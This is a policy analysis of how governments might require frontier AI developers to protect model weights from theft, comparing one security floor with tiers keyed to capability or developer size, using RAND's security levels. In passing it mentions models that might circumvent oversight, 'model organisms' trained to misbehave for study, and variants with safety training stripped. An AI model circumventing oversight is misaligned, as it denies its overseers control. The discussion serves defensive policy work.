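# One Security Floor or Tiered Requirements for Developers of Frontier AI

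## Model weights, security levels and what a rule can be tied to

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in a file, which runs to terabytes for the most advanced models. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. Governments are now deciding how well the companies that train the most capable models must protect these files from theft, and whether one standard should bind all of them. Some people want a single minimum for everyone who holds such weights, because a thief needs only one copy. Others would set stricter requirements for models that can do more damage, or looser ones for small companies. Most of the vocabulary for comparing these positions comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation.

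### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and doesn't need the training data or know-how. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights), which may be possible to infer from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the theft of research ideas. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a stolen training recipe helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to follow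 it.

A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls do not apply to a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, points out that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer put into the model.

The developer also cannot get the file back, because anyone who has it can copy it and the developer cannot count or delete the copies. RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. For the same reason, RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies once a developer has published the weights. Security rules therefore concern weights that someone still keeps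 private.

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses intellectual property and perhaps its lead over competitors, but other people bear the rest of the harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, lists faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics as possible results, and these could harm people who were never the company's customers. A company that sets its security budget by its own losses will therefore spend too little to protect the public, even if it calculates those losses correctly. This is the basic case for having a rule, whether or not the rule has tiers.

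A holder is any organisation with a usable copy of the weights, which can include a cloud host, a contractor or an outside evaluator as well as the company that trained the model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the routes of attack and notes that they can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Outside organisations can also expose a model to unauthorised use without holding its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. Using a model is less serious than possessing its weights, but a rule that covers only the developer's own premises would miss both when they happen through an outside organisation.

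### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which class of attacker a system should stop. Its team interviewed 32 experts and assigned controls to each level based on which attackers could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack.

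| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | A control that first appears here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
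| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes every control from the levels below it. SL3 adds insiders to the threat model. RAND leaves employees out at SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, researchers can still run experiments on the model, but through an interface that doesn't give them the weights file directly.

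The SL4 control relies on the weights file being large. For example, if a connection physically cannot pass more than ten kilobytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than three years. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, or are ineffective and seriously hinder that work.

The drawbacks become obvious at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a cross-industry task force, would put each set of weights in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Large transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

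A law can rely more on the lower levels of the scale than on the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures already suffice against everyone to the claim that no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND writes that an SL4 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and the task force hopes only to give companies the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. SL3 is much closer to something a law could require of a company. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, RAND breaks the level down into 262 controls and expects that an organisation can put them in place within six to 12 months.

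RAND wrote the original levels as a guide for security teams, expressly not as a compliance regime. A legislator who names SL3 today can at least point to a detailed list of measures, but SL5 is still a goal, and experts disagree about how to reach it and whether it can be reached at all.

### Where developers stand

Little is publicly known about which security levels frontier developers have reached, and the available assessments are estimates. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She added that there was no public statement of their levels. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It also credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with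 limits on outgoing data, which the company enforces in its network but not yet in hardware.

Each figure is one author's judgement, and neither author cites an audit. The two estimates are consistent with each other and with Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which states a need to "quickly and dramatically improve" the company's preparedness, including against theft of its models. If the estimates are roughly right, a floor at SL3 would require little new work from the leading companies and a good deal from those that lag behind, while a floor at SL4 would require security work that no company is known to have finished.

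### Two ways to depart from a single floor

A law that names a security level can still set different requirements for different holders and for different models. The word "tiered" can refer to either kind of variation, but a rule can treat all holders alike and still be stricter for some models than for others. Below is one invented rule for each combination.

| | One level for all frontier-class weights | Level rises with what the model can do |
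|---|---|---|
| Same duty for every holder | Every holder keeps frontier-class weights at SL3. | Every holder keeps them at SL3, or at SL4 if the model passes a test for dangerous cyber skills. |
| Duty depends on the holder's size | Holders with revenue above $200 million a year keep them at SL3; smaller holders keep them at SL2. | Larger holders keep them at SL3, or at SL4 if the model passes the test; smaller holders keep them at SL2, or at SL3 if it passes. |

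(Frontier-class weights are those of a model at or near the most advanced capability of the day, whoever holds them.)

If a company of 4,000 people and a start-up of 40 each have a model that passes the cyber test, the top-left rule requires both to reach SL3, and the top-right rule requires both to reach SL4, which the start-up may struggle to afford. The bottom-left rule requires SL3 from the company but only SL2 from the start-up, although the two models are equally dangerous. If the company then sent the start-up a copy of its model for evaluation, the bottom-left rule would require only SL2 for the copy, even though the file is identical to the one the company must protect at SL3. Whether a thief would then target the start-up instead is a separate question about how far everyone's protection depends on the least protected holder.

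Capability tiering and size tiering depart from a single floor in different ways, and each needs its own argument. If SL4 seems excessive for a model that can do little harm, that is a reason to tier by capability (the right-hand column) but not by developer size (the bottom row). The worry that 40 people cannot run an SL3 programme is a reason to tier by size, and it would apply just as much if every model were equally dangerous.

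Some proposals already use the right-hand column. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, patterned on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and specify the safeguards each level requires. Several developers have written their own policies that also match safeguards to what a model can do.

### What can trigger a duty

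Every cell in the grid needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a developer or a model under the rule. Even the simplest rule needs one, because someone has to decide which weights count as frontier-class.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about an eighth as many two years later, far below a threshold set at 10²⁶. Anthropic (2026), in a framework it proposed in June, acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may come to make more sense for this reason.

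Tested capability directly measures what the rule is meant to address. But someone has to build the test, and nobody can run it until the model exists. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 uses this trigger. It requires three agencies to build a classified benchmark that determines which models count as "covered", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order attaches only a voluntary pre-release review to that result, so it shows that a government is willing to use the trigger, but not that the trigger can support a binding duty. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also warns that companies may never evaluate some of the variants they make for internal use, including ones with the safeguards removed. As one remedy, RAND had suggested in 2024 applying strong protection by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed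 them.

Revenue measures the size of a business and, very roughly, its ability to pay. A regulator can find it in the company's accounts, and some American state laws use it, but it gives no information about any particular model. A well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it earns much. Research spending is more closely tied to AI development because it counts money that goes into building AI, and Anthropic's framework sets a threshold of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a cloud host or an evaluator could hold a complete copy of the weights and spend almost nothing on AI research.

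Training compute and tested capability are the same for every copy of a model, no matter who holds it. But if a rule depends on a company's revenue or research spending, whether it covers the model can change when someone else obtains the weights.

### A duty to protect and a duty to publish

The grid applies to rules that set a security level. A law can instead require developers to publish their own security practices and let them choose the level. The level of protection could then differ at every company, even though the same requirement applies to all of them.

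Outsiders can hold a developer to its published commitments only where the text is precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. The scores cover risk management as a whole, not just weight security, and the reviewers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

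A company can also publish one standard for itself and another for everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its recommendations for the industry and its own roadmap in separate chapters. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, notes that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry while continuing with its existing protections, and argues that the company should try hard to meet any standard it thinks everyone should have to meet. Both statements would satisfy a disclosure law.

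Illinois has gone further than requiring disclosure. From 1 January 2027, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft of and tampering with model weights, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A duty to adopt safeguards requires a specific level of security only when a statute or regulator names the attacker to stop or the controls to install. Otherwise, a company at SL2 and a company at SL4 could both claim to comply.

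Someone then has to check a developer's security level, because outsiders can't see it the way they can see revenue. A separate report from RAND outlines four ways to do this: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer help from government.

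## The case for one protection level for every holder

Someone who wants to run a frontier model without its developer's controls needs one usable copy, and it doesn't matter to them whose copy it is. The argument for a single protection level builds on this in four premises:

1. The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, not on the size of the organisation that held it.
2. Models near the frontier can stand in for one another, so a thief who fails to get one can do much the same things with another.
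3. A thief who has a choice takes the copy that is easiest to take.
4. No developer has enough reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits everyone else.

The conclusion is that only a minimum binding every holder protects the public, and that a law has to set it.

If harm, substitution and easy copies work as described, security has a weakest-link structure, in which everyone is only as protected as the least secure holder. Suppose five companies hold comparable models, four of them at SL4 and one at SL2. A crime syndicate (OC3) can't break into the four, so it steals the model from the company at SL2, and the public is as exposed as if all five were at SL2. Raising that one company to SL3 would do more to keep the syndicate out than raising the other four to SL5.

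### How well the premises hold up

The premise about harm is hard to dispute, because a stolen model works the same no matter who held it before. It follows that two holders of the same model should protect it equally well. But the premise doesn't settle whether a weaker model needs as much protection as a stronger one, which depends on whether a thief could use the weaker model in place of the stronger.

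There is fairly good evidence that models from different developers can substitute for one another in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The gaps may be smaller among the leading American companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites models from two rivals, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as evidence of rapid progress in autonomous hacking.

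A few months can still matter a great deal. The same essay cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. On that measure, a model eight months behind the leader has at most a quarter of its capability. A state agency that wants the best model may not accept an older one, however easy it is to steal. Nobody needs to steal GLM-5.2, because its developer published the weights. A floor is therefore useful only for weights more capable than the best anyone can download, and that range shrinks whenever a strong open model appears.

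The premise about easy copies depends on thieves being able to compare targets and choose freely among them. This seems plausible for a syndicate that wants any model good at hacking, but less so for an agency ordered to penetrate one particular company.

One reason for the premise about incentives is that a developer bears only some of the harm from a theft. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, adds that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't. A third reason is that if a thief can steal from a less protected company instead, extra spending by a well-protected one does the public little good, so even a public-spirited company has little reason to raise its security first.

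The leading companies have probably reached SL3 without a law requiring it, but they haven't yet paid for full protection against states. Their promises may not last either. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have retreated from or found ways around their own safety pledges over the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants mandatory federal standards, and its claim is about safety commitments in general, so it is only indirect evidence about weight security.

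### Proposals that come close to a uniform floor

*Closing the AI Security Gap* explicitly proposes a floor. Frontier companies would jointly commit, in their published safety policies, to security that would defeat OC4 attacks, meaning the standard operations of leading state agencies. The paper also recommends that the US government provide technical and financial help. But the floor would apply only to internally deployed models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model, and security above it would rise with risk. A company could keep its public flagship at SL3 and its riskier internal models at SL4.

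This leaves a gap by the logic of the weakest link, because if the flagship is nearly as capable as the internal models, a thief can take the flagship and strip out its safety training. The essay defends the approach on practical grounds. Companies can try out stronger security on a few models before extending it to all of them, and the author sees no sign that the government will force them to do more.

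Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that Congress require AI companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though he cites no documented theft. Wiblin names no security level, but keeping out the Chinese state would require at least SL4, and SL5 if Beijing makes the theft a top priority. The condition would apply only to companies that want to train something more powerful, so a cloud host or a developer content with its current model could carry on as before.

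IFP proposes a national effort over two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, so that it is available if it becomes strategically important. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, and would end in government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. IFP leaves open whether the government would later require companies to adopt SL5, pay them to, or let them decide. Small pilot facilities could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out, after training, to need this protection. The plan is compatible with reserving SL5 for the most dangerous models.

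So all three proposals allow models to be treated differently, but none exempts a holder for being small. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does exempt smaller companies. It calls for developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, but its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

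### Which holders and models a floor must reach

A rule that strictly followed the four premises would apply to every copy of the weights, including those held by companies other than the developer. Cloud hosts are the most obvious example. When a developer rents a data centre, the host usually controls the building, the guards and the machines, while the developer controls much of the software. Neither can reach SL3 alone, so the rule has to assign responsibility for each security measure.

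Contractors more often have access to a model than possess its weights, as in the April 2026 breach at Anthropic. A floor that applied only to possession would not cover them. The SL5 task force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, addresses the physical side of this problem. It would let vendors into protected areas only with a continuous escort by fully vetted staff, and would pass security requirements down to suppliers' subcontractors.

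A uniform floor is harder to apply to evaluators, because other safety proposals depend on them. Anthropic and ARI both want independent outsiders to check developers' work. If each evaluator receives a copy of the weights, each new evaluator is another holder to protect. A developer can avoid this by letting evaluators query the model through an interface, but Thiergart and colleagues list further training and studying a model's internal workings among the tasks that need direct access to the weights. Under a uniform floor, outsiders would probably have to do such work inside the developer's secure facility, which would make them more dependent on the company they are checking.

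Then there are the models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds:

- models for internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models
- "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
- versions with fewer restrictions for trusted specialists, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber
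- versions that developers fine-tune on hazardous data to find out how dangerous a model could become.

Some of these variants would be more useful to a criminal than the public product. OpenAI's own policy partly addresses this risk by requiring additional safeguards during development for models that reach, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" capability level, whether or not it releases them. But a variant that nobody tests, or that falls just short of Critical, might not be covered.

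The essay's remedy is an inventory of all internal models and an automated process to decide which of them need full testing. A uniform floor would make much of this sorting unnecessary, because a company that gives every version of a frontier-class model the same protection doesn't have to work out which ones are dangerous before securing them. This is one of the better arguments for uniformity, and it holds even if thieves don't move from one company to another. The drawback is that some harmless variants get expensive protection.

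### The AI Diffusion rule as a precedent

The US government has already written security conditions for places where companies store model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, included them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Much of the rule concerned chips, but it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

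Under the regulatory text, BIS (2025) required a licence to export these weights to any country. An exception waived the licence for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. They could receive the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the storage facility met three sets of requirements:

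- **The data centre.** It had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for approving cloud services, plus some further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- **The weights.** They had to sit on devices that no other organisation used, and every interface to them needed a limit on how fast data could leave. If the full weights could leave through an interface within six months, that interface had to be a narrow one, built for a defined purpose such as answering queries. For a one-terabyte file, six months works out at about 63 kilobytes a second.
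- **The staff.** The operator had to vet people with access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The narrow interfaces and the attention to insiders resemble SL3. More important for the uniform case, the requirements applied to the facility, whoever ran it, and did not exempt small companies. A related part of the rule let approved data-centre operators import chips. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, each needed its own approval, and an owner that could not vouch for every requirement had to get assurances from the other companies involved.

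In other respects the rule was far from uniform. A developer that kept its weights in the United States exported nothing, so the security conditions did not apply to it. The same weights could legally have weaker protection in Virginia than in Brazil. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes the conditions as aimed at destinations outside the United States that pose heightened risks.

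BIS also left out published weights and any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. The cut-off would have risen as open models improved, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect only capabilities that a thief could not get by downloading an open model. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign data centres produced with controlled chips. A national floor needs a similar provision to reach developers abroad.

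Commerce never enforced the rule. It announced that decision on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, calling the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and citing American innovation and dominance in AI. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished withdrawing it. By then, the 15 January 2026 deadline for the storage requirements had passed.

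BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce had already used export controls on frontier models in a different way in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models. The letter restricted access to those models but set no general standard for storing weights.

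The Diffusion rule is therefore useful mainly as an example of drafting. It shows that a regulator can set detailed, auditable conditions wherever weights are stored, though it can't show whether those conditions would have prevented a theft.

### Where to set the level

A uniform floor needs a single level, and every candidate has a serious drawback.

SL3 is the easiest level to put into law, because RAND's list of 262 controls already exists. A floor at that level would mostly affect the holders that lag behind, which are the ones the weakest-link argument is about. Even with that floor, a leading state agency could still steal from any of them.

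SL3 may also become less protective over time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. If AI tools let a ten-person OC3 operation, such as a crime syndicate, do the work of a hundred people, it approaches the capability of an OC4 attacker and the same controls no longer stop it. A law could define its floor by the attacker to be stopped instead of by a list of controls, which goes out of date, but compliance would then be harder to check.

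SL4 matches the OC4 proposal and would offer real protection against states, but nobody is known to have fully implemented it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* itself asks companies to identify which improvements towards SL4 they can make now and to publish timelines for them, so the author evidently doesn't expect full compliance soon. Regulators would also have to work out much of SL4 for themselves. At a July 2026 workshop run by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, speakers presented RAND's SL3 standard, the task force's SL5 draft and CAISI's framework for an AI data-centre standard, but the SL3 and SL5 documents don't spell out SL4.

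SL5 is the only level meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and the obstacle is time. Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to requirements that companies must plan years ahead:

| Area | What the SL5 draft requires | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed rooms on the model of US intelligence facilities, with shielding against radio emissions | Builders should include the shielding from the start |
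| Chips | AI chips that decrypt weights only internally and can refuse access to the computer they sit in | Chip makers need years to develop such features, and buyers must ask for them early |
| Staff | Vetting in five grades, with at least two people of the top grade present in protected areas | Private vetting may not be enough, and government help could require new legal authority |
| Incoming data | Isolation and screening of all outside data for hidden attacks | Reliable screening is an unsolved research problem |

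Current chips fall short, partly because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on a separate processor and chip makers' commercial security assumptions leave out physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029 only if companies start now. In May 2025 Thiergart had given the goal as within three years, so 2029 would be later than first planned. Once the groundwork exists, they want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

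SL5 may be available sooner for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that organisations can already build SL5 facilities for this purpose with proven technology, though the next step is still detailed design and prototyping. But the facilities would have fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

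A company could use a facility like this to run a finished model for a few important customers, but not to train the next model. If a law imposed SL5 on every holder today, frontier training would probably have to stop until suitable sites existed. Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, might welcome this, but a government that wants its companies to stay ahead would not. The SL5 draft would let each company decide which models are capable enough to need SL5, rather than require it of every holder. Its main intended user is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research.

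### Raising the floor on a schedule

Supporters of a floor can reply that it could rise over time. A law could require SL3 within a year and SL4 by a stated date, with SL5 to follow once the necessary facilities and chips exist. Every holder would still face the same requirement on any given day.

Building standards this way has some support. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, recommends a standard for AI data centres that starts from current good practice and develops in phases. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests adding AI-specific requirements to a proven general standard. The SL5 draft already does this with NIST's catalogue of security controls, so some of the work for a lower level should carry over to a higher one. The Diffusion rule also had a modest phase-in, giving companies four months to comply with most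 of it and a year to meet the storage requirements.

A published schedule would help most with the measures that take longest to put in place. A company that knows SL5 is coming can design its next building to meet it and negotiate with chip makers while it can still influence their plans. Several large customers with the same deadline would have more influence than one.

Still, a floor that rises on a schedule is weak in its early years. While it is at SL3, states can steal the weights they want, and raising it later does not protect weights they have already copied. Companies also have to believe the deadlines will hold. Any company that spent early to meet the Diffusion rule's January 2026 deadline got no legal benefit, because Commerce had announced eight months before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Companies might now reasonably wait to see whether the next deadline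 survives a change of government.

Dates are also a poor guide to danger. A model that needs SL4 could arrive two years before the schedule requires SL4, or two years after. A legislature could instead tie each increase to what models can do. If the increase applied to every holder of frontier-class weights, the floor would stay uniform, but holders of less capable models would pay for protection that only the most capable model needs. If it applied only to models that had reached the specified capabilities, the law would tier its requirements by capability.

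## The case for requirements that rise with a model's capability

Supporters of capability tiering want protection to match the damage a thief could do with the model, regardless of the developer's size. A model that could help design a new pathogen would need much stronger protection than one that mainly writes marketing copy, even if both cost the same to train.

The case for requirements that rise with a model's capability is mostly about cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving a model from SL3 to SL4 costs a company $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 1%. On average, the move prevents 4% of the harm a theft would do, so it is worth the money if that harm exceeds $1.25 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.04). If a theft would do only $100 million of damage, the company is spending $50 million to prevent $4 million of expected harm.

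The harm in this sum excludes anything the thief could have done with a model that anyone can download.

Strong security also slows research, because staff lose direct access to the weights. A single level for all frontier-class weights will therefore be too strict for some models or too weak for the most dangerous ones. Tiers avoid that problem if someone can tell early enough which models are dangerous, and most objections to tiers question whether anyone can.

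### How a tier works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes rules of this kind as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain capability, the developer has to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April version, gives a detailed account of how to do it:

1. Define the dangerous capability. Google starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities it would need. It measures the harm against a world without generative AI.
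2. Test for it. Google gives the model the tools and extra computing time that someone misusing it would probably have, and looks at how close it comes.
3. Assign a security level to the capability in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate it once the model exists.
4. Secure the weights before a model gets there. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level. When a model reaches the alert, staff assess the remaining distance and draw up a response plan.

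The last step matters more for theft than for misuse by customers. A company can add filters to a chatbot the week before release, but a thief can take the weights as soon as training produces something worth having. Security also takes a long time to build. RAND expects an organisation to need six to 12 months to reach SL3, and according to the UK government's assessment, capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. A company that needs the full 12 months would have to start three doublings early, when its best model has an eighth of the capability in question, and one that needs six months would have to start at about a third. Progress on benchmarks may not closely match progress on, say, weapons design, but an alert set just below the threshold would clearly come too late.

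### What developers' policies require

Google names a recommended level for each dangerous capability and gives its reasons, which makes its choices easy to argue with.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources do severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | These people are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 theft |
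| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Defenders can automate and adapt after a theft, so the cost to innovation is probably not justified |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | Much of the acceleration will come from the systems around the model, which the thief doesn't get |
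| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | SL4 | None: a thief with enough computing power could soon build far more capable models, so the cost is worth it |

SL2+ is Google's extension of RAND's SL2. It adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team. RAND assigns those attackers to SL3, but Google reserves some of the heavier controls, such as preventing any one person from reaching the weights alone, for the next tier up. Google adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific controls.

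The reasoning about weapons has a gap, because the people who would benefit most from the model don't have to steal it themselves. A syndicate could steal it for its hacking abilities and sell copies, or an insider could post it online. All of a model's abilities are in the same file, so the security level ought to depend on the most capable attacker who wants the model for any purpose. On that view, a model that states want as a hacking tool needs protection against states partly because of the biological knowledge it contains.

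Anthropic sets different thresholds. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. Once a model can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new kinds, it recommends something close to SL4 for the whole industry. It recommends roughly the same level for models that automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. Such a doubling would surely count as "substantially accelerating" under Google's policy, which recommends only SL3 for that capability. So two of the best-resourced developers, both using RAND's scale, recommend security one level apart for similar capabilities. Only the higher level requires defences that hold against the ordinary operations of leading states.

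At the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed that standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by states. It has added ambitious security research aimed at the best-resourced attackers, but it won't commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if careful developers stop to build defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

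The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls that meet a corresponding standard. For Critical capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, the framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate controls. That is a tougher consequence than Google's, but the framework doesn't specify which attackers the controls would have to stop.

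This general approach is widespread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, analyzes twelve developers' policies and lists both capability thresholds and security for model weights among the elements the policies share. Several of the policy versions it covers are now out of date.

Google's own policy provides the strongest case against leaving security levels to company policies. Google writes that its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire frontier field applies them. It also lets itself accept a lower level if that level matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense for a single company. But if every developer reserves the same right, one careless company gives all the others a reason to lower their security. A law that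 sets the level for each capability would remove that option.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. No outsider has confirmed that the weights will be secure enough by January, but the company was right to set a higher standard and hold back the training run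 until it could meet it.

### Tiers that governments write

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes close to a capability-tiered security rule. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under this chapter, each developer sets a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and it must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models. Developers can phase in the security measures as a model's capabilities grow. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

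Every security goal must cover attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3. Developers largely decide whether to defend against states as well, subject to what regulators will accept. METR (2025) has written a template policy, based mainly on the chapter, that includes a place for risk tiers. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in the EU and California, applies the company's risk assessment and mitigation process to models it has deployed externally and to some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. This scope is sensible for harm done by users but poorly suited to theft, since someone can steal a model that the company never releases.

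*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that the government, rather than developers, set hazard levels. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with full access to facilities and models. Among other things, they would check that each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft.

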